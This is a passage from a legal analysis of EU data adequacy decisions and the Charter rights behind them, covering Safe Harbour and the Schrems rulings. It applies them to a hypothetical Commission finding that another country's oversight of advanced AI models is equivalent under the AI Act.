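# Fundamental rights in data adequacy decisions and the judicial review of AI safety equivalence findings

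## Recognising another country's rules: data adequacy, equivalence and the question for AI

An equivalence finding is an official decision that a foreign country's rules and supervision achieve results comparable to one's own, so that complying with the foreign rules counts as complying with domestic ones. The European Union (EU) uses such findings in fields as different as financial services, plant imports and air transport. In data protection law, these findings are called adequacy decisions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses them to declare that a country outside the EU protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. An adequacy decision must respect individuals' rights under the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter), which has bound the EU's institutions since December 2009. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has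 struck down two adequacy decisions that failed to do so.

A finding of this kind about advanced AI is still hypothetical. It would concern catastrophic AI risk, the risk that an advanced AI model causes or enables mass casualties or comparable harm, including through loss of human control. It is unsettled whether people hold a right against this danger in the way they hold rights over their data, and what role courts would play if the Commission made such a finding.

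### Why a state recognises foreign rules

Governments write rules for their own territory, but goods, services and many of the dangers that come with them cross borders. The OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it* presents this mismatch as the main reason for regulators to cooperate. The mismatch leads to duplication for firms. When the technical rules of two countries differ, a manufacturer may need two product ranges, according to *International Agreements (Mutual Recognition Agreements - MRA)*, a guide from SECO, the Swiss government's economic affairs office. When the importing country does not accept tests from the exporting country, the manufacturer pays for testing twice. Service firms face a similar problem with data. Banks, travel companies and online schools all need personal data to function, as Saluste (2025) points out in *Cross-Border ‘Data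 Adequacy’ Frameworks under GATS Article VII*, and a firm that works in several countries must follow each country's law on sending data abroad.

A state could remove the burden by exempting foreign firms from its rules, but it would lose the protection those rules give. It could instead apply all its rules to every foreign firm, which would keep the protection but discourage trade. *Equivalence as Emerging Principle of EU External Relations Law* (Spatti, 2026) presents equivalence as the way to avoid this choice. The state admits foreign firms that follow their home rules, provided those rules give the same protection. This keeps the protection only if the home rules meet that condition, so it matters who checks them.

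An adequacy decision removes the need for separate safeguards for exporting personal data. Until January 2026, a Dublin company that wanted a contractor in Brazil to process its customer records needed what EU law calls appropriate safeguards. The Data Protection Commission's *Transfers of Personal Data to Third Countries or International Organisations* explains that for most organisations these are standard contractual clauses, which are model terms approved by the European Commission. The clauses bind both sender and recipient, and the individuals concerned can enforce them against either. A multinational group can instead adopt binding corporate rules, an internal code that a data protection authority has to approve. Since the European Commission's adequacy decision on Brazil, the Dublin company needs neither and can send the data there as it would to Belgium. It must still have a lawful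 ground for using the records, because an adequacy decision covers only their export.

### Findings and agreements

The Commission makes equivalence findings unilaterally, though it talks to the foreign government, often at length. It must keep monitoring the foreign system afterwards and can withdraw the finding. Spatti notes that the foreign country has no legal means of contesting a refusal or withdrawal.

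According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a mutual recognition agreement is a treaty under which the importing country accepts the results of conformity assessments on certain industrial goods. The Commission negotiates it on instructions from the Council, where the governments of the member states sit. This recognition is usually narrow. A laboratory in the exporting country tests a product against the importing country's rules, and the importing country trusts the laboratory, so the two countries' rules need not be similar. Even so, the European Commission cites estimates that such agreements raise the value of exports by 15 to 40 per cent. The arrangement between Australia and New Zealand goes much further, since goods that a trader may lawfully sell in one country can generally be sold in the other. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*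 includes case studies of that scheme and of the 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States.

The terms in use blur the distinction between unilateral recognition and recognition by agreement. In January 2026 the EU and Brazil announced "mutual adequacy decisions", which the European Commission called agreements in the headline of *The EU and Brazil conclude agreements to create the biggest area*. Legally, the decisions were separate acts, and either could lapse without the other. The Commission adopted its decision on 26 January and Brazil adopted its own the next day (Kanstinger, 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*). The difference matters less in world trade law, because the relevant article of the General Agreement on Trade in Services covers both recognition by agreement and recognition "accorded autonomously". Saluste argues that adequacy decisions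 fall under that article, although the EU has never notified one to the World Trade Organization.

The legal form matters for judicial review because a court that annuls a unilateral finding removes an act of one EU institution and, as a rule, does not put the EU in breach of a treaty.

### Adequacy decisions and who holds one

The Commission makes adequacy decisions about other countries under Article 45 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It must consider the country's respect for the rule of law and human rights, its legislation (including the rules on when public authorities may access personal data), the remedies open to individuals, the independence of its data protection supervisor, and its international commitments. The Court of Justice requires the country's protection to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, which means as effective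 in practice but not necessarily identical.

The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* sets out a four-step procedure. The Commission makes a proposal. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, gives a non-binding opinion. Representatives of the member states must then approve the draft, and the Commission adopts it. For Brazil the formal part was quick. The Commission asked for the Board's opinion on 5 September 2025, received the 145-page opinion on 4 November and adopted the decision less than three months later. The Commission must review each decision at least every four years and may amend, suspend or repeal it. The European Parliament and the Council can ask it to do so at any time, but only on the ground that the Commission has exceeded its powers.

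Sixteen countries and territories now hold an adequacy decision, according to *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026). Seven are in Europe (Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Andorra, Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man and the Faroe Islands) and five are in the Americas (the United States, Canada, Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay). The other four are Japan, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand. The European Patent Organisation has also held one since July 2025. Kenya may be next. In November 2026, the European Commission's *EU and Kenya hold successful digital dialogue* announced that the technical negotiations were complete but the formal steps were still to come.

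These decisions differ widely in scope. Brazil's covers public bodies as well as private firms. Canada's covers only commercial organisations subject to its private-sector privacy law. The American decision covers only companies that sign up to a set of commitments called the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. More than 3,700 had done so by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Only the United Kingdom also has a decision covering police and other law enforcement data.

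The current EU adequacy decision for the United States is the third. The Court of Justice struck down the first two in 2015 and 2020, in Schrems I and Schrems II. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the General Court to annul the third. That court, which is the first to hear cases that individuals and companies bring directly against EU acts, dismissed his claim, and his appeal to the Court of Justice is pending. The Court of Justice also answers questions from national courts, known as preliminary references, including whether an EU act is valid.

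### Protecting a right and reducing a risk

Challenges like these rely on the fact that data protection law, unlike many other fields of regulation, protects a right that belongs to a particular person. Suppose a hospital clerk looks up a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity and tells nobody. The neighbour has lost no money and suffered no injury, but the clerk has still infringed her right, and she can complain about it. The hospital cannot answer her complaint by showing that its records are safe on average, or that very few patients have their files read in this way.

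Dam safety rules, by contrast, protect everyone in the valley together. A regulator may require a dam to withstand a flood expected once in ten thousand years. The regulator measures success by how likely the dam is to fail and how many people would die if it did. If a failure would kill 5,000 people and the yearly chance of one is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is five deaths a year. Stronger rules that cut the chance to 1 in 10,000 reduce the expected loss to half a death a year. Some risk remains, and somebody has to decide how much further reduction is worth paying for. A villager who thinks the regulator chose badly shares her grievance with the whole valley.

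An official comparing a foreign system with the domestic one faces different questions under the two kinds of law. For data, the official can ask whether a person whose file goes abroad keeps her protections there, and whether an independent body will hear her complaint. Much of the answer lies in statutes and institutions, although how they work in practice also matters. For dams, the official must judge whether the foreign regime lowers the expected loss by about as much as the domestic one does. That takes engineering and forecasting. Competent experts can disagree about the result without either side making a plain mistake, and for rare disasters there may be no track record to settle the matter.

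The two differ in emphasis, and real laws mix them. The GDPR requires more of organisations whose use of data is riskier. The people below the dam have a right to life, and under European human rights law a state can have a positive obligation to protect people from harm by others, as well as a duty not to harm them itself. It is hard to say how far that obligation extends to a disaster that may never happen, and the case of AI depends considerably on the answer.

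### The sample finding

The test case here is a hypothetical equivalence finding. In it, the Commission decides that country X's oversight of the most capable AI models is equivalent to the EU's, and so exempts X's developers from the matching duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Those duties concern systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harms specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Systemic risk includes catastrophic AI risk but also covers other harms.

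Without the finding, a developer in X that offers such a model in the EU has to satisfy the EU's requirements as well as those at home. The finding would make the developer answerable to X's supervisor on these matters, and the EU would rely on that supervisor. This concedes more than an adequacy decision does, because the GDPR continues to apply to a foreign company that offers goods or services to people in the EU even if its country has an adequacy decision. The sample finding would replace the duties themselves, as some equivalence findings in finance do when they let foreign firms serve EU clients under home-country rules. If X's supervision turned out to be poor, the danger would fall on the population at large, and nobody could easily claim to be more exposed to it than anyone else.

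### Three expectations

In data protection, judicial discipline helps keep the Commission honest. This is the pressure on an authority that comes from a real prospect of a court examining and annulling its finding. Adequacy decisions also have a rights basis, because they must satisfy a fundamental right held by individuals as well as serve the purposes of a statute. The sample finding about X might have no rights basis, and there are three rival views of what would follow.

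On one view, courts would review an AI safety equivalence finding only weakly, so a lax finding could stay in force. A judge who cannot measure the finding against a right is left with the Commission's technical assessment, and EU courts usually annul such assessments only for manifest error, meaning that they are plainly wrong or badly reasoned. Spatti offers some support for this view. She finds that the Commission has less discretion over data than over financial services, and she thinks this is "likely because fundamental rights are at stake". The "likely" is fair, since comparing two fields can suggest a cause but hardly establish it.

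Another worry is that the Commission might grant, keep or withdraw the finding for political reasons that have nothing to do with the quality of X's oversight. In the standard example, from finance, the Commission let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse in 2019, and observers took this as retaliation in a dispute over a wider agreement between Switzerland and the EU. X might similarly lose its finding over steel tariffs. But politics affects data protection too. Spatti has no doubt that economic considerations influenced the American adequacy decisions, and the Commission itself described the Brazilian one as a "geopolitical signal". Anyone who expects a rights basis to keep politics out therefore has to explain how. A rights basis can clearly give a court grounds to annul a finding that is too generous, but it is harder to see how an individual's right to data protection could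 make the Commission grant or keep a deserved finding.

Another view is that precise statutory conditions and broad access to the courts matter, rather than the rights basis. A court can check whether the Commission met precise conditions whatever interest they protect, and if the law lets enough people bring a case, the Commission faces a real prospect of losing. On this view, how secure the sample finding is would depend on its statute. The history of adequacy decisions gives this view some support. Spatti attributes the Commission's shrinking discretion over data to both the judgments of the Court of Justice and the more detailed criteria in the GDPR. The order of events slightly favours the rights explanation, because the Court decided Schrems I in 2015, the year before the EU adopted the GDPR. But the 1995 data protection directive already barred transfers to countries without adequate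 protection, and an individual was willing to sue. Data protection alone therefore cannot show how much the right, the statute and the willing litigant each contributed. That requires a comparison with fields where the three do not all occur together.

The disagreement is also easier to handle if the process is divided into four parts. The first is the standard, which covers what the Commission must establish about X before it may call X's oversight equivalent, and where that requirement comes from. The second is access to court, since even a demanding standard cannot be enforced in court if nobody has standing to invoke it. The third is the intensity of review, or how far judges examine the evidence themselves rather than defer to the Commission's view of it. The fourth is what happens after an annulment, when the Commission can obtain better protection from the foreign country or adopt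 much the same finding again.

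## The law on which an AI safety equivalence finding would rest

The Commission can adopt an equivalence finding only if a law empowers it to. For the sample finding about country X, that power would most naturally belong in the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which contains the duties from which the finding would release X's developers. The Act does not currently grant this power, but its aims and definitions still matter because the legislature would probably draw on them in drafting a new clause, and a court would interpret the clause in light of them.

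### Treaty bases and aims

Every EU law needs a legal basis, meaning an article of the treaties that authorises the EU to pass it. The AI Act has two, both in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Article 114 lets the EU harmonise national laws so that its internal market works properly. Article 16, which is also the legal basis of the GDPR, gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data and lets the EU legislate to secure it.

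Under Recital 3, one of the numbered explanations at the head of the AI Act, only three sets of rules rest on Article 16, all about law enforcement: those on remote biometric identification, on assessing the risk that individuals pose, and on sorting people by biometric traits. Everything else in the Act, including every duty on developers of advanced models, rests on Article 114. The Act's full text accompanies a commentary by the Leuven law professor Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The July 2026 amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), rest on Article 114 alone.

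The sample finding could be challenged on fundamental rights grounds even though its parent rules are market rules, because the Charter binds the EU's institutions whichever treaty article they act under. The 1995 data protection directive was also an internal market measure, and the Court of Justice struck down an adequacy decision made under it in Schrems I. The choice of article does affect how much a claimant has to argue. Article 16 specifies the right that data protection law must secure. Article 114 only requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection when it proposes rules on health and safety, so someone challenging the sample finding would have to rely on a right from elsewhere, most plausibly the Charter right to life.

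The Act's stated purpose helps such a claimant somewhat. Under Article 1, as reproduced by AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, the Act aims to help the internal market run smoothly and to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and the fundamental rights in the Charter. Smuha nevertheless calls the Act "product safety legislation at heart", and for advanced models that seems right. The EU feared gaps in protection and feared that member states would fill them with 27 different sets of rules.

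### Systemic risk

The Act's strictest duties for models apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The definition that accompanies *Article 55* requires a systemic risk to be specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products other firms build on it. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

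The definition of systemic risk treats harm to fundamental rights as one kind of harm among several, so a model that endangers public safety can pose a systemic risk whether or not it infringes anybody's rights. Catastrophic AI risk clearly fits the definition. Recital 110's examples include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, weapons of mass destruction, and models that make copies of themselves. They also include harm to democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content. A country might be very good at preventing mass casualties but do nothing about discriminatory content, so whoever drafts a recognition clause will have to decide whether the country must match the EU on all systemic risk or only on catastrophic risk.

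The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. The European Commission says this threshold is under review. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is harmless enough to be exempt from the stricter duties. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, and the model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

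### What developers of these models must do

*Article 55* imposes four duties. A developer must evaluate its model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. The sample finding would lift these four duties. It would presumably leave in place the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as those on copyright and on summarising training data, since X's safety supervisor would have no reason to enforce them.

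Article 55 does not fix how much risk may remain after mitigation. The Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025, sets out a method for deciding this. Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the chapter must identify the systemic risks, analyse them and judge whether they are acceptable, using criteria it has set out and justified in advance. Every signatory has to consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The chapter also calls for outside evaluators to test most new models. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to fifteen days, for serious injury.

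If each developer proposes its own acceptable level of risk, the law gives the Commission no single EU level to compare with X's. The Commission can still compare procedures, or what developers in the two places actually do.

The code also has limited legal force. In the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council removed the Commission's power to approve a code by formal act and give it general validity, saying that codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a developer complies with the Act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and developers may rely on a code that passes.

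The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* explains. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes the start of enforcement as the end of a grace period.

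### No clause for foreign oversight

The Act has no clause that lets the Commission recognise another country's oversight of advanced models, though several of its provisions resemble such a clause.

Article 39 is the provision most likely to mislead. It allows testing bodies in a foreign country to do the work of the EU's "notified bodies", the organisations that check certain high-risk AI systems before sale. The EU must first have an agreement with that country, and the testing bodies must meet the EU's requirements for notified bodies or, in the words of the European Commission's *Article 39*, "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". As in most mutual recognition agreements, the EU would be trusting the testing bodies, so that country's own AI law could be strict, lax or absent. Recital 127 explains Article 39, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* confirms, and ties it to the EU's world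 trade commitments and to mutual recognition agreements. Article 39 could not help a developer of advanced models, because the Act does not require a notified body to approve them.

Article 2(4) comes closer, because it makes an exemption from the Act depend on how well a foreign country protects fundamental rights. It exempts foreign public authorities that use AI under agreements on police and judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states, provided that their country's safeguards for those rights are adequate. But the provision covers police forces and courts, not companies that develop models.

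The European Parliament and Council could have added a foreign recognition clause in the 2026 amendments, but they added an equivalence clause that operates only between EU laws. The new Article 2(13) concerns high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts and toys. Where one of those laws gives equivalent or higher protection for health, safety or fundamental rights, the Commission may limit the matching requirement of the AI Act, as long as this does not reduce the overall level of protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems and requirements concerned, and either the Parliament or the Council can block its decision within three months.

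The amendments also postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, banned certain AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent, and widened the AI Office's powers over AI systems. They did not change the definition of systemic risk, Article 39 or the four duties in Article 55.

### A route around a formal finding

*Article 55* could already achieve part of what the sample finding would. It requires a developer that follows neither the code nor an official European standard to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". A developer in X could submit the tests and risk assessments it had prepared for X's supervisor and, if the Commission accepted them, avoid doing the work twice. But the developer would still be bound by the EU duty, and the Commission would still have to assess each developer separately.

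The Commission might go further and announce in guidance that it will normally treat compliance with X's law as adequate. For X's developers, this would be close to an equivalence finding, but no legislature would have set the criteria. An opponent would also struggle to have the guidance annulled, because EU courts annul only acts intended to have binding legal effects. Such guidance is therefore probably a greater concern than weak review of a formal finding.

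### The legislation the finding would need

A formal finding requires an amendment to the AI Act, which the Commission would propose and the Parliament and Council would adopt. The Commission cannot make this change under its existing powers to update the Act, which let it adjust matters such as the computing threshold and the documents that developers must keep. Releasing all of a country's developers from the central safety duties is a much larger step. Article 114 would probably be the legal basis again. The EU's regulation on markets in financial instruments also rests on it and contains equivalence clauses.

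The amendment would have to set the conditions X must meet, list the duties that would no longer apply, and provide for monitoring, withdrawal and emergencies. If the finding had transferred supervision completely and the AI Office learned that a model from X was helping people to make a pathogen, the Office could only ask its counterpart in X to act. A cautious legislature would therefore let the Commission keep its powers to evaluate and restrict models while the finding was in force.

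The legislature would also choose the form of the finding. Adequacy decisions are implementing acts, which need the approval of member states' representatives. Article 2(13) uses delegated acts, which the Parliament or the Council can veto. A veto would let the Parliament block a lax finding, but also a deserved one for an unpopular country. Under either form, the legislature must make the essential choices itself, so it could not leave the Commission free to recognise any country it likes.

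A treaty with X could also provide the legal basis, since the EU's international agreements take precedence over its ordinary legislation. But the EU could not then withdraw recognition on its own unless the treaty allowed it.

### Recognition clauses elsewhere

SB 53, which California enacted on 29 September 2025, includes a clause for recognizing future federal AI safety rules, but not foreign ones. The law requires large developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and assess catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Governor Gavin Newsom presented the law as a model for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

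Under that clause, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident reporting rules. The federal reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter, and the document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document. As long as it does, California treats it as complying with the state's reporting rules. The other duties in SB 53 still apply. If the federal document stops meeting the conditions, the Office must revoke the designation.

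Two features would be worth copying in the EU. First, the clause covers only incident reporting, which is the easiest part of AI oversight to compare on paper. Second, California can still punish a developer that opts for the federal standard and then breaches it, because the breach violates SB 53. The state therefore adopts the content of the federal rule without depending on federal officials to enforce it, whereas the sample finding would depend on X's officials for enforcement. The Office has to act by regulation, and Californian law generally allows any interested person to ask a court to declare a regulation invalid. A challenger could argue that the federal standard was not substantially equivalent, though a judge might well give the Office some latitude.

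New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, shows why such clauses are useful. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 normally allows 15 days. A developer subject to both laws must report the same incident twice, by different deadlines, and a federal reporting duty could add a third report unless the states agreed to accept the federal report in place of their own.

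Congress could remove the duplication more bluntly by overriding, or pre-empting, state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed that July by 99 votes to 1. Pre-emption of this kind involves no finding of equivalence, so state protections would fall even if the federal government put nothing in their place. A court would decide only whether Congress had the power to override them and had done so.

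The most ambitious proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, is for a new international organisation that would certify jurisdictions whose oversight of civilian AI meets international standards. It follows the model of civil aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering regulation, where international bodies already assess how well states supervise their own industries. Participating states would refuse imports of goods that embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could deny those jurisdictions specialised chips.

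The organisation would decide by measuring each country against a common standard. That would remove one of the Commission's difficulties, because nobody would need to work out how much protection the EU's own system gives. One government would also find it harder to withhold recognition over steel tariffs, though states can apply pressure inside international organisations too. Judicial review looks weak, because an individual who thought a certificate undeserved would have no obvious court to contest it in and could at best challenge the national law that gave it effect.

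### Likely criteria for the sample finding

The duties in Article 55, the Commission's enforcement powers and the criteria for data adequacy together suggest six criteria that an EU statute would probably apply to X. For each, the table below separates what an official could establish by reading X's law from what would require a judgement about risk.

| Criterion | What X's legal texts can show | What needs a judgement about risk |
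|---|---|---|
| Binding duties | Whether developers must assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and the penalties if they do not | Whether the law covers the dangerous models and demands enough of them |
| Independent evaluation | Whether outsiders must test a model before release, and who qualifies | Whether their tests would detect a dangerous capability |
| Incident reporting | Which incidents developers must report, to whom and how fast | Whether the reports give useful warning of worse to come |
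| Power to halt a model | Whether the supervisor can stop a release or order a withdrawal | Whether it could act before serious harm occurred |
| Independent supervisor | Rules on appointment, dismissal and funding | Whether its staff can challenge a developer on technical matters |
| Enforcement record | Very little, since the evidence lies in past decisions and penalties | Whether few penalties mean good compliance or timid supervision |

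Incident reporting and the power to halt a model are the easiest to check by reading the law. Even there, a reader can find a difference without learning whether it matters. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. If X used the Californian figure, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be subject to Article 55 in the EU and to nothing comparable in X. People who test models would have to judge whether such a model could help to cause a catastrophe, and their answer may change within a year as developers learn to get more out of the same computing power.

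The statute would also have to specify whether strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. X might test for biological weapons more thoroughly than anyone in Europe but barely look at cyberattacks. For EU product laws, Article 2(13) compares individual requirements and separately protects the overall level. If the legislature took the same approach to X, poor oversight of cyberattacks would count against the matching EU duty however good the biological testing was. A test of overall protection alone would be more flexible, but it would depend almost entirely on the right-hand column of the table, where a challenger has the least to rely on.

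X could pass a purely textual test by copying the AI Act word for word, even if it never enforced the copy. A checklist of binding duties would also miss work done voluntarily, such as the testing of advanced models that the UK's AI Security Institute built up through agreements with developers. Comparing enforcement records is meant to catch both cases, but a comparison made in December 2026 would have very little EU enforcement to draw on, because the Commission has held its own enforcement powers over these models for only four months.

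## The standard: how Charter rights came to govern data adequacy

The 1995 data protection directive let the Commission declare that a foreign country's protection of personal data was "adequate", but it did not define the word. In 2015 the Court of Justice gave it a meaning drawn from the Charter, which the Court has since applied to a treaty with Canada and to American surveillance law. The drafter of a clause for the sample finding could easily leave "equivalent" undefined too.

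### The rights behind the word

Article 7 of the Charter gives everyone a right to respect for their private and family life, home and communications. Article 8 adds a right to the protection of personal data, which it sets out in unusual detail for a fundamental right. Anyone who uses personal data must do so for specified purposes and with either the person's consent or another legitimate basis in law. People have a right to see the data that others have collected about them and to have it corrected. An independent authority must supervise compliance. Article 47 entitles people to an effective remedy before an independent and impartial tribunal when someone violates their rights under EU law.

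Article 52(1) allows limits on Charter rights, including those in Articles 7 and 8. A limit must be set out in law, respect the essence of the right, and be proportionate, meaning that it is necessary and genuinely serves a public interest or protects other people's rights. For example, a police wiretap under a judge's warrant limits the suspect's right to private communications but can still be lawful.

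Article 16 TFEU contains both the right to data protection and the same requirement for independent supervision as Article 8 of the Charter. Because this requirement is in the treaties as well as the Charter, the EU legislature could not drop it from the GDPR. Judges mostly rely on Article 8, however. In Opinion 1/15, on the treaty with Canada, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2017) referred only to Article 8 because it sets more specific conditions for using data.

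Article 45(2) of the GDPR turns these rights into criteria for the Commission to assess abroad. The Court of Justice of the European Union quotes it in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (2020), known as Schrems II. The criterion on remedies reflects Article 47 of the Charter, and the one on an independent supervisor with adequate enforcement powers reflects Article 8. The Commission examines legislation, including laws on national security, defence and criminal justice. It also examines the rules on sending data onward to further countries, since protection in Brazil would mean little if a Brazilian firm could pass the records to anyone. Only the criterion on international commitments has no obvious counterpart in the Charter.

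### From "adequate" to "essentially equivalent"

The Court first interpreted "adequate" under the 1995 directive, which did not contain this list. The directive required the Commission to consider all the circumstances of a transfer and gave some examples, such as the nature of the data and the rules in force in the foreign country.

The case concerned Safe Harbour, the Commission's adequacy decision of July 2000 for the United States. An American company could receive data from the EU if it declared to the US Department of Commerce that it followed a set of privacy principles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, could act against a company that broke this commitment. By September 2013, 3,246 companies had signed up. In June 2013, Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian user of Facebook, complained to the Irish data protection authority that Facebook's Irish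 subsidiary was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could obtain them. The authority rejected the complaint. Schrems challenged the rejection in the Irish High Court, which referred a question to the Court of Justice.

In *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), or Schrems I, the Court started from the wording of the Commission's power. The foreign country had to "ensure" adequate protection through its domestic law or international commitments, to protect individuals' private lives, freedoms and rights. The Court concluded that the power implemented the Charter's obligation to protect personal data, so the EU's high level of protection had to continue after the data left. The foreign country therefore had to offer protection "essentially equivalent" to what the directive, read in the light of the Charter, guaranteed within the EU. Under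 a weaker test, companies could escape the EU's rules by processing data abroad.

A foreign country may protect personal data by different means from the EU's, but those means must work in practice. The Commission therefore has to examine both the country's rules and how it secures compliance with them.

The step from "adequate" to "essentially equivalent" is larger than the Court made it look. In ordinary usage, adequate protection is good enough, which could be well below the EU's level. The argument about escape also doesn't depend on a fundamental right. Under the sample finding, a developer could avoid the AI Act's safety duties by moving to X, so a court could insist on real equivalence there for much the same reason. The Charter mattered more for the content of the test. Once the Court had decided on equivalence, it had to know what the EU itself guaranteed, and it found an answer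 in the Charter and the judgments interpreting it.

The legislature accepted the Court's reading. The GDPR, adopted about six months later, still uses the word "adequate" in Article 45, but Recital 104 explains that the foreign country should guarantee protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's.

Safe Harbour failed this test. Its principles bound companies but not American public authorities, and companies could depart from them whenever national security, the public interest or law enforcement required it. The Commission had made no finding that American law limited the authorities' access to the data, or that Europeans had effective legal protection against it. The FTC could deal with commercial disputes but had no power over state surveillance.

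The Court of Justice struck down the decision on a narrower ground than the judgment is known for. It held that the Commission had never stated that the United States in fact ensured adequate protection by its laws or commitments. The Court did not examine the content of the privacy principles or formally rule that American law was inadequate.

### The essence of a right

Schrems I also identifies two kinds of legislation that restrict a right more than is ever permissible. A law that gives public authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. A law that gives individuals no legal means of seeing, correcting or erasing their data fails to respect the essence of the right to effective judicial protection.

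Suppose a government reads everyone's email and can show that this prevented three bombings. Judges assessing proportionality have to weigh that evidence and ask whether a narrower power would have worked as well. But if the law breaches the essence of the right, they don't need to consider how useful the surveillance is, because Article 52(1) makes respect for the essence a separate condition that no public interest can outweigh.

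The Court seldom finds that a measure breaches the essence of a right. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down the EU's own Data Retention Directive, which required telecoms companies to store records of who had contacted whom, when and from where. The Court found that the essence of the right to private life was intact because the records did not include the content of messages. It ruled the directive disproportionate, and its press release, *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014), described a particularly serious interference that went beyond what was strictly necessary. In *Schrems II*, the Court did not examine whether American surveillance breached the essence of the right to private life, because it could decide that part of the case on proportionality.

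The distinction between content and records is open to criticism, since a year of someone's location data may reveal more than a year of their messages. But judges can apply it by reading the law in question, without estimating the harm that surveillance does or prevents.

### Why Safe Harbour lasted fifteen years

Safe Harbour had a rights basis from the start. The 1995 directive's stated aim was to protect fundamental rights, especially privacy, and its preamble cited the European Convention on Human Rights. The national security exception was also public in 2000. Evidently, the existence of a right and a visible flaw was not enough to invalidate the decision.

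The EU institutions proclaimed the Charter in December 2000, five months after the Commission adopted Safe Harbour, but it became binding only in December 2009. EU law had recognised privacy as a right before the Charter. The Charter gave data protection its own article, which requires independent supervision, and Article 52(1) set out the conditions that any limit on Charter rights must meet.

In June 2013, Edward Snowden disclosed the surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Schrems relied on the disclosures in his complaint that month, and the Irish High Court found that they showed a "significant over-reach" by the agencies. They also prompted the Commission to examine its own decision. In November 2013 it reported that every company involved in PRISM, one of the NSA's large collection programmes, appeared to be in Safe Harbour, and that Europeans had no redress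 against the surveillance. It concluded that Safe Harbour could not continue as it was, but that revoking it would hurt the companies that used it, so it chose to negotiate with the United States. Two years later the Court cited the Commission's reports to support its judgment against the decision.

The April 2014 judgment on data retention gave the Court a standard to compare American law with. It required any law that interferes with privacy on this scale to set clear and precise rules, include minimum safeguards against abuse, and go no further than strictly necessary. Schrems I cites it for almost every statement about the level of protection inside the EU. The Court had recently applied the same requirements to the EU's own legislation, which made it harder to dismiss them as a pretext for attacking American companies.

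The three changes came too close together to measure their effects separately. The disclosures were probably necessary, because the Irish authority had rejected the complaint partly for lack of evidence that the NSA had accessed Schrems's own data. But the disclosures alone led the Commission only to negotiate. The Court could use what had emerged since 2000 because it considers events after a finding's adoption when it reviews the finding's validity. A right written into the statute behind the sample finding might likewise go unused for years, until a leak or an accident revealed how X's supervisor really worked.

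### American surveillance law in Schrems II

In July 2016 the Commission replaced Safe Harbour with a new adequacy decision, the Privacy Shield. This time it examined US surveillance law at length and concluded that US authorities' access to European data would be limited to what was strictly necessary. The Court therefore had to decide whether that conclusion was correct.

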